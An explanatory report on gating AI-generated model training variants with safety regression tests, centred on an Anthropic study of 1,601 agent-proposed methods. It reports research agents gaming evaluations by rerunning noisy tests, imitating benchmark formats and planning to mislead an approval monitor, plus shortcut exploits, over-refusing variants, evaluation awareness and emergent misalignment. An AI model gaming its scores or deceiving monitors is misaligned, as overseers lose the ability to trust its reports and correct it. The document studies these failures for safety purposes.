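# Automated safety regression testing when AI research agents generate many training variants

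## Background: research agents, training variants and release gates

Automated safety regression testing means automatically rerunning a set of safety tests on every new version of an AI model to check whether it has lost a safety property that its predecessor had. A safety property is a behaviour the developer wants to rely on, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent or keeping to a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. The method comes from software engineering. Criscione and Lekies (2024) apply it to language models in *Automated Regression Testing Framework for Large Language Models* because further training can bring back undesirable outputs that safety training was meant to prevent, and the pace of research makes such relapses hard to track. That pace has since risen, partly because AI systems now do much of the research.

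### From recipe to model

A large language model computes its answers using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct word slightly more likely. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet answer questions well. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the base model on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, which means having the model write its own answers, scoring each one with a reward, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models learn refusals and most other safety behaviour largely during fine-tuning.

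The training recipe is the data, objectives, settings and code that determine how a model is trained. A recipe change can alter any of these, for example by putting more mathematics in the data mix, rewarding shorter answers, penalising the model for drifting from an earlier version, or raising the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). A training variant is the model that results from one proposed change. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), a software agent repairs safety faults in a small open model. On each attempt, it may alter the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the size of the add-on set of weights that it trains, the share of ordinary training data in the mix, and the emphasis on each class of harmful prompt.

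Each variant needs its own tests because the same weights contribute to many behaviors. A training step that improves arithmetic also changes weights involved in refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can yet predict the side effects from the training recipe. When Zhang and colleagues applied settings tuned for one model to another of similar size, the second model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. When they fine-tuned the first model on published data meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), its safety failure rate rose.

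A test result therefore applies to one set of weights, though some evidence carries over to later models in a weaker form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists experience with prior models as one of four supports for the claim that severe hidden misalignment in its new models is very unlikely, and it argues separately about the specific training processes behind the new models. Resemblance to a safe predecessor is useful evidence when the training recipe has barely changed, but less so after a few hundred changes, particularly if no person has read them all.

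### Regression testing, and where a model differs from a program

Suppose a calendar program has a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Four stored tests check that it returns yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for 1900 and 2023. A programmer rewrites the function to run faster but forgets that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The tests run automatically and within seconds show that the function now returns yes for 1900, so the system rejects the change. This kind of fault is called a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does. If the tests had covered only 2023 and 2024, they would have missed it.

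The same terms apply to models. A safety regression is the loss of a safety property that the previous accepted model had. A regression suite is the set of tests, fixed or periodically refreshed, that developers rerun on every variant to detect such losses. The baseline is the model they compare the variant with, usually the last one accepted. Criscione and Lekies describe a system that sends stored tests to each new version of a model, collects the results, and can connect to the pipeline engineers use to ship code.

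The leap-year function is easier to test than a language model, though, because it always returns the same answer for a given year. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it can refuse a prompt one day and comply with the same prompt the next, with no change to its weights.

The result of a safety test is therefore a rate. If the baseline complies with 10 of 1,000 harmful requests and the variant with 12, the variant may be slightly worse, or the two may be equally safe and the difference due to chance. Chance alone moves a count of that size by about three in either direction. Developers have to set a margin, which is the largest apparent loss against the baseline that they will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 1% on general capability tests, but the scores they report on those tests have an uncertainty of around 2.5 percentage points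 either way, which is wider than the margin.

Grading adds uncertainty too. Some checks are mechanical, such as searching for a forbidden string, but deciding whether an answer would really help a poisoner takes judgement, and people can't read thousands of answers. Developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs and sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, and made its task easier by telling it whether each request was unsafe and what a proper response would look like.

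The last difference is probably the most serious. No document lists every unsafe thing a language model might do, so developers can't know everything they have left untested, as they can with the leap-year function, which two lines of text specify completely. Zhang and colleagues start from a single bad example and have an agent invent variations on it, adding five or six new classes of prompt in each of ten rounds. This is a sensible way to widen a suite, but it covers only faults similar to the one somebody noticed first, so a variant can pass every test for sycophancy and still have learned to misreport its own work.

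### The research loop and its two gates

A research agent is an AI system that proposes recipe changes, runs the training and reads the results with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) documents a case small enough to follow from start to finish. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to find ways of training a stronger model using only the guidance of a weaker one. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

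(score of the trained strong model − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (best score the strong model could reach − score of the weak teacher)

A value of 0 means that the strong model was no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached its full potential.

In each turn of the loop, an agent proposes an idea, perhaps a new weighting of the training examples, then writes the code and runs the training, which produces a variant. It submits the work to an evaluator, here a remote server, which returns a score. The agent then posts what it has learned to a forum that the other eight can read, and proposes another idea. Two human researchers had spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and 800 cumulative hours of agent work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97%.

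The loop in that experiment optimized a score and had no separate safety condition. A gate, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting a model based on test results, supplies one. A research gate sits inside the loop and decides whether to keep a variant, and a variant that passes may become the baseline for the next proposal. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent, which made 30 attempts at each fault, an explicit rule. The model had to fail on fewer than 5% of harmful prompts and stay within the capability margin. Among the settings that met both conditions, the agent was to prefer those where the model refused the fewest harmless requests.

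The precision of such a rule depends on the number of prompts tested. Zhang and colleagues had, on average, somewhat over a thousand harmful prompts per fault, and they set aside roughly a tenth, from unfamiliar classes, for a final check. On those prompts, their repaired model failed 5.3% of the time on sycophancy. With about a hundred prompts, the difference between 5.3% and the 5% limit is less than one answer.

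A release gate is the check at the end of the process that determines whether a model is deployed. It runs far less often than earlier checks, and only on a finished candidate, so it can include slower tests and human review. Company safety policies and some laws also affect it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the process at a large developer. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, test it at scale, look for bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. People still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

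Variants that pass the research gate still need testing at the release gate, because the research loop usually runs on small models under simplified conditions. The best method from Anthropic's nine agents recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics tasks the agents had not worked on, but only 47% on coding. Anthropic then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems and found no statistically significant improvement. A method that shows no harm on a small model could presumably likewise prove harmful on a larger one.

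The opposite mistake is to run safety tests only at the release gate. By then the candidate may contain dozens of accepted changes, and it is hard to tell from a failed test which one caused the failure.

### How much of the research is already automated

The most direct figures come from the laboratories. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborative level or above, and none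 was at AL5.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. The company reported that an automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second monitor reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

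In an account dated 6 September, OpenAI measured its agents' work in hours. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a good deal. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the ratio as a measure of how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

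Both sets of figures are self-reported. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary, and Anthropic built its index from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders cannot inspect. The figures also don't count training variants, so they show only indirectly how many models would have to be tested at a gate. That number can be large even for a single project, as in Anthropic's August 2026 study, which dealt with 1,601 training methods.

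Newer evidence supports this. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarised on 3 November a stock-market filing in which Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Two days later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the nearest thing to an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the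 estimated pace drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the conclusion on trust.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Staff had told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant. Research therefore appears to be heavily automated but still directed by people, though they are directing less of it.

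Human attention is already the limiting resource. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which Anthropic's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Ordinary code review had become a constraint by June, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. An automated gate on training variants addresses the same shortage of human attention.

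### What a gate can get wrong

A gate can err by accepting an unacceptable variant (a false pass) or rejecting an acceptable one (a false rejection). Tightening the rule reduces false passes but increases false rejections, unless the developer also runs more or better tests. The number of false passes also depends on the base rate, the share of proposed variants that are unacceptable, which developers seldom know in advance.

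A release gate's error rate that looks harmless for one variant applies again to each of the next thousand, and the agent learns from every score as it searches for variants that score well. Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when a team tests new variants on the same data after earlier results have influenced its proposals. The usual protection is a held-out test, with content and results hidden from whoever proposes the variants. Anthropic's nine agents showed why this protection matters. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests and read off the result. The researchers caught both and disqualified the entries.

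The gate itself also needs checking. Anthropic's filing lists evaluations and safety audits among the tasks that Claude increasingly automates, so models from one family may write the change, train the variant and grade it, and they could all miss the same problems. A spot check, in which a person audits a variant chosen at random from those the gate accepted, provides evidence that doesn't come from those models. The value of spot checks depends on how many variants people have time to examine and on the audit sensitivity, which is the probability that an auditor who examines an unacceptable variant recognises that it is unacceptable.

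## One documented case: 1,601 training methods and the gates they had to pass

Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), probably provides the fullest public record of such gates in use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had research agents repair ten known safety faults in small open models and recorded all 1,601 training methods the agents proposed. The first released version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has long appendices on which variants the gates rejected and why.

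A method in this study is a complete program that takes a target model, trains it and returns new weights, so each method that runs yields one training variant. The baseline is always the target model before the method trains it. An agent may borrow another agent's code, but its method still starts from the original weights. Small regressions therefore cannot accumulate across accepted changes, as they can when each accepted variant becomes the new baseline.

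### Five agents, one fault at a time

The ten faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request), prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in a document the model is processing) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked a target model with two to seven billion weights and plenty of room to improve.

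In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents, each running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the fault in parallel until their scores stopped rising or 48 hours had passed. They followed much the same loop as Anthropic's earlier nine agents, with a separate evaluator and a shared forum, but they also had a leaderboard and needed approval for each training program before running it. Training took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. The agents produced between 150 and 220 methods for most faults, but only 44 for reward hacking.

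Many of those methods were similar. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. If the common technique has a side effect, most variants in a run will probably share it.

### How the score works

The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that counted towards their score, and the target model's starting score on each, but never saw a test question. For each benchmark the evaluator calculated how much of the available room for improvement the method had used:

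(score of the trained model − score of the untrained model) ÷ (1 − score of the untrained model)

A perfect score is 1, so the result is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for no change and negative for a regression. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

Suppose a model starts at 0.50 on each of three jailbreak benchmarks and scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 after training. It has closed 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The product of these fractions is 0.064, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 0.40, so the method has closed 40% of the safety gap. If the third benchmark had stayed at 0.50, its fraction would be zero and so would the geometric mean, although an ordinary average would be 0.40. An agent therefore has to improve at least a little on every benchmark to score above zero.

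The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (on sycophancy) and 96% (on reward hacking). These figures can hide very uneven progress across benchmarks. The winning sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on one of its three benchmarks and 33.3% on another, which implies that it closed less than a tenth on the third.

### The checks on each method

Before any training, a monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the program's code. It approved the method only if the training data contained nothing copied from the agent or another frontier model, nothing generated by a larger model, and no benchmark material in any form. Approval covered only that exact code, so the agent had to apply again if it changed a line. The evaluator did not score anything unapproved.

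The agent also had to write a short paper describing the method, its motivation, its data and its settings, without results. Another monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. The system then froze the paper so the agent could not invent a new rationale once it knew the score. People could read these papers, but there were far too many methods for anyone to check by rerunning the training.

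The main reviewer was the same model as the agent, so the two could miss the same problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that shared weights, data and training may make research outputs from AIs more correlated than those from people.

After training, the agent submitted the weights rather than answers, and the evaluator ran the tests and returned only aggregate scores. The held-out data was stored under a separate user account on the machine that the research process had no permission to read, so keeping it hidden relied on the operating system rather than on the agent's good behaviour.

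The last gate tested capability and was meant to stop an agent from making a model safer by making it less able. The evaluator gave each variant 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. For each benchmark, it computed a 95% confidence interval, the range of scores compatible with the result after allowing for chance. It rejected a variant only if that interval lay entirely below the untrained model's on at least one benchmark.

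The intervals are wide because there are so few questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate passes a variant unless its score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and that it "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". On 200 prompts, a 12-point drop means 24 fewer correct answers.

The winning methods used much of that allowance. General knowledge held up on eight of the ten faults, but instruction-following fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The winner for reward hacking, which scored 96%, also lost 10 points in mathematics. Any one of the drops in instruction-following could be chance, but if rises and drops were equally likely and independent, all ten would be drops only about once in a thousand tries. The ten results are not fully independent, because some faults shared a target model, but it is still much more likely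 that the methods really weakened instruction-following.

Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its public summary that Claude had found fixes for all ten faults "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues are more careful in the retitled version of the study, which changes "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving".

### Whether the gains carried over

A method could raise scores on the benchmarks it was optimised for and have no effect elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark per fault. It had to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones, but with different material. For prompt injection, they held out a test in which the model uses software tools. On all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score for each fault and applied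 it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains persisted.

They had used the held-out benchmark to choose the methods, so they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, an open-source auditing tool that had played no part in the choice. An auditor model receives a description of the fault, invents a new scenario designed to provoke it, and talks to the target for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every fault and at almost every conversation length.

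This is good evidence that the winners were real improvements, at least on the mechanism each suite targeted. By design, the held-out benchmark provides little evidence about neighbouring mechanisms. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying because of instructions as separate problems, and fixing one may not affect the other.

The evidence is worse for methods lower on the leaderboard. For each of two faults, the audit covered four methods, from the bottom, lower end, middle and top of the ranking. All eight had passed the capability gate and had positive safety scores. On deception, the method from the bottom had a Petri rating of 8.1, significantly worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The middle method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the uncertainty. On prompt injection, the middle method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points and the winner by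 6.6, so the upper half of the leaderboard added only 0.4 points.

So a gate that accepted any variant with a positive score would have passed a model that had become more deceptive. Ranking near the top of the leaderboard was also poor evidence that a variant was safer than one in the middle, although eight methods are too few to determine the shape of the relationship. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benchmarks could no longer distinguish between methods, the small models had reached their limit, or the gains were continuing too slowly to detect.

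The number of optimised benchmarks mattered a great deal. In one experiment, a team of agents worked on prompt injection and was scored on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, which the full suite would have included, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Yet the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the held-out tool-use benchmark, so a gate that used only the optimised benchmark and that held-out test would have passed it comfortably.

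A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. It used three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. Of the 453 variants they trained, 405 passed the gates. Each team improved on its own benchmark. On the three refusal benchmarks that a team had not optimised, its winning variant's average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one benchmark up and two down.

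In the same experiment, the agents could raise the score on the HarmBench benchmark with variants that refused more requests. The variants that an over-refusal gate rejected had closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. One rejected variant complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate's minimum was 58%.

### Ten faults at once, and five gates

The main runs measured one fault at a time. If a repair for sycophancy had made the model more willing to reveal private information, neither the score nor the gates would have detected it. This is a serious gap in a regression test, and Chen and colleagues addressed it in two further runs on much larger open models, GLM-4 with 32 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Twelve agents with eight chips each spent a week on each model. Petri audited every submission in 548 adversarial conversations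 and rated ten safety dimensions together, including deception, child safety and harmful uplift (giving real help to someone with a dangerous aim).

Many dimensions were already close to their best value, so a plain geometric mean would have been zero for almost any method. The revised score is the geometric mean over only the dimensions that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten dimensions that improved. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of five dimensions and leaves the other five unchanged scores 0.5 × 40, or 20.

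They kept the capability gate and added four more:

- A coherence gate rejected models that had started to produce babble, which a judge would otherwise rate as harmless.
- An evaluation-awareness gate rejected models that had become more likely to notice that they were under test, since a model that does so may behave well only during the test.
- A no-regression gate rejected any model that had become worse on one of the ten dimensions by more than chance could explain.
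- An over-refusal gate rejected models that refused reasonable requests measurably more often than the untrained model.

| | GLM-4, 32B | Qwen2.5, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections that included over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score that passed | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest score rejected | 48.02 | 54.42 |

Over-refusal accounts for nearly all the rejections, including those of the submissions with the highest safety scores in both runs. On the 32B model, the rejected submission with a score of 48.02 scored higher than the winner on nine of the ten dimensions, but it and every submission that scored between the two failed the over-refusal check. On the 72B model, all twelve rejected submissions that outscored the winner refused too often, and the top four had also become worse at school mathematics. Without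 the over-refusal gate, the search on the 32B model would have selected a less useful model with more than twice the winner's safety score.

The agents' best accepted variants barely passed the over-refusal gate. The judge rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and almost every conversation with an untrained model got a 1. The limit for the 72B model was 1.005, and a submission failed if the lower end of its confidence interval was above that. The winner averaged 1.015, with an interval from 1.004 to 1.030, so it passed by 0.001. Over 548 conversations, that margin is equivalent to about half a rating point in a single conversation. A rejected submission with a safety score of 42.81 had an interval starting at 1.011. Chen and colleagues report that the 32B winner passed its own limit with no margin.

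Both winners refused more often on average than their untrained models, but they passed because the evidence of an increase was not strong enough to fail them. The increase was tiny in absolute terms. However, the gate used ratings from the adversarial audit conversations and had no separate set of ordinary requests, so it may not have captured how often either model would refuse a normal user.

The gate against losses on any dimension, which was the closest to a safety regression test, fired only twice on the 32B model and never on the 72B. Chen and colleagues conclude that repairing one fault did not measurably damage another. But smaller losses were common. The rating for harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 submissions on the 32B model and in 51 of the 227 on the 72B. Chance would push some variants below the baseline, particularly on a dimension where most methods achieved little.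 These counts therefore don't mean that 135 models became more dangerous, though some may have, by less than the audit could detect.

In the main runs, Petri served as an independent test because nobody had optimised against it. In the week-long runs, the agents received its ratings after every submission and searched for methods that improved them, so a better Petri rating can no longer serve as independent confirmation.

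### A weaker model repairs a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model that Anthropic was going to release. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model by Epoch AI's index of general capability, could create training data but not new training methods. It worked on ten faults at once. Its submissions were scored with Petri and had to pass gates against regressions in any of the ten faults, in evaluation awareness and in over-refusal. In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues add that some submissions failed because the audit itself was invalid.

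The agent tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8, and needed about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison favours the agent, which had optimised for the ten faults in the audit, and the audit covered nothing else. A released model has to be safe in many other respects, and Chen and colleagues say that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment. Still, the result makes it plausible that agents will soon need only a few days to produce candidate repairs for production models. Developers would then need gates that can handle those models too.

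### The 39 methods that cheated

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. The records were too long to read at once, so the monitor split them into pieces, rated each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5, and flagged a record if any piece scored 4 or higher. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601, or 2.4%.

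In 26 of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score because the evaluator's measurements varied from run to run. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that approves methods, for instance by planning how to present a banned idea as something generic. Some cases belong to more than one group.

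Only one of the 39, a rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became a reported winner. The reruns are still the most instructive cases for designing a gate, because an agent could gain from a noisy test just by taking it twice, without seeing hidden data or misrepresenting its code. The same noise also raises honest agents' scores. Chen and colleagues point out that each winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, a problem that grows with the number of variants.

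That bias also affects the study's comparison with people. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt each. Their ideas had to pass the same capability gate, and on three of the seven faults no human idea both passed it and scored above zero.

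The figure of 39 is a minimum because it counts only what the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its lucky runs, and a monitor that depends on candid reasoning would be least reliable against such an agent.

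### What the gates left untested

All of this concerns known faults that already had tests. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which a 30-minute training run and a short audit cannot reproduce. The capability gate covered only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, so a variant could have lost any other ability without anyone noticing. Existing tests also become less useful as models improve and get nearly everything right, so developers have to replace the questions with harder ones.

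Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research that is hard to judge. They expect optimisation to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues reply that in their study, tests fixed in advance decide whether a repair works, rather than open-ended human judgement. The reply is fair but incomplete, because people still chose the tests, and the agents' results depended heavily on that choice. After its earlier experiment with nine agents, Anthropic similarly said that the bottleneck was moving from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

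Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer might repair sycophancy in an early version of a model and then train the model for weeks on programming and long office tasks. Since a test result applies to one set of weights, the developer would have to rerun the tests to know whether the repair had lasted.

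## How often a recipe change damages safety

How far developers can trust a passing result depends on the base rate of unsafe variants. If one variant in ten thousand is unsafe, even a mediocre gate will rarely let one through, but if one in three is unsafe, even a good gate will do so regularly. Developers have to estimate this rate from experiments run for other purposes.

Some experiments on recipe changes measure small safety losses in a large share of variants, such as complying with a few more harmful requests in every hundred. Others measure severe losses that are probably rare in ordinary development, such as a model starting to recommend violence. A study designed to provoke a severe loss can show how bad the loss gets, but not how often it would happen by accident.

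### Harmless training data

The best-documented safety loss comes from harmless training data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful responses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two newer small models on the same collections and gave them 440 unsafe instructions. Both models carried out substantially more of these instructions after fine-tuning on either collection.

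The loss of safety varies widely. In *HyperSafe* (2026), fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), harmless fine-tuning raised one model's rate of compliance with harmful test requests from 0% to 83%. Avoiding the training examples that conflicted most with its safety training reduced that rate only to 54%.

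The measured damage also depends on which benchmarks are used. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) found that fine-tuning guard models, which screen requests and answers for harm, on harmless data raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 9.2% to 17.1%. The increase was 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.2 on another, so a suite that contained only the second would have missed most of the damage.

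Researchers disagree about why this happens. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe one account, in which refusals depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and ordinary training overwrites that part. They also cite work that finds no such clean separation between safety and capability. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in each collection but replaced the human answers with the model's own. Harmfulness then rose far less, so the damage seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or style. Chen and colleagues report that 74% of the methods in the 1,601-method study used text the target model had generated itself, which may be one reason so few of the agents' repairs did measurable harm.

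The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on ordinary conversations, using four training methods that use little compute and up to six combinations of settings, and repeated each run three times. A separate model judged the answers to 330 harmful requests. Across the 235 variants analysed, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and some variants became safer.

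The spread of safety changes is more informative than the average. Under IA³, a method that rescales some of the model's internal signals, the changes had a standard deviation of 3.08 points. Under P-Tuning, which learns an artificial prompt and adds it to every input, it was 10.88. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero and the largest acceptable drop were 5 points, about 5% of the IA³ variants and 32% of the P-Tuning variants would be unacceptable. With a 10-point margin, those rates would fall to under 0.1% and about 18%. The real gap between the methods was probably wider, because IA³ tended to improve safety and P-Tuning to reduce it. So there is no single base rate even for harmless fine-tuning of small models, and the choice of margin alone can change the rate several-fold.

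Taraghi and colleagues found that safety losses were frequent but mostly small. They excluded 19 variants that had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation, although a capability gate would presumably have rejected those. Some categories of harm changed more than the averages show. Five of the eleven shifted significantly, four of them for the worse, including privacy violations and child abuse content.

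### Narrow training data and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found a much more severe kind of loss. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security holes, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

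According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues also trained control models on secure code and on insecure code presented as teaching material, and neither dataset had the same effect. Two recipes can therefore produce very different models even when they contain the same code and differ only in how the user asks for it. Someone reading the recipe change would have little reason to expect this difference.

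Later experiments found very different rates. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial data raised the misaligned rate of Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Dickson in which nine open models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before. Asking for the answers in a structured data format doubled the rate.

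Domingues and colleagues made the comparison more systematic. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and tested each of the 104 results on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

(rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

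A model that goes from misbehaving in 20% of answers to 60% scores 0.5. Average scores across all the datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general capability, so part of its score may reflect a less competent model. Qwen's low score may be due to its unusual architecture, because the add-on weights did not reach much of it.

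The datasets were chosen to cause harm, so we can't use these 104 runs to estimate how often an ordinary recipe would. The controls are more useful. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the average deterioration was close to zero. They trained gently, with a single pass at a low learning rate, which may explain why they didn't see the large losses from harmless data described above.

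A test with one overall score can easily miss this kind of damage. Most researchers use the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. On those questions, the models trained on insecure code averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale above. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

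It is also unclear how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning did produce misalignment, but the result was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. This suggests that emergent misalignment is not inevitable, but it also makes safety gating harder, because a variant's similarity to one that passed is weaker evidence that it is safe.

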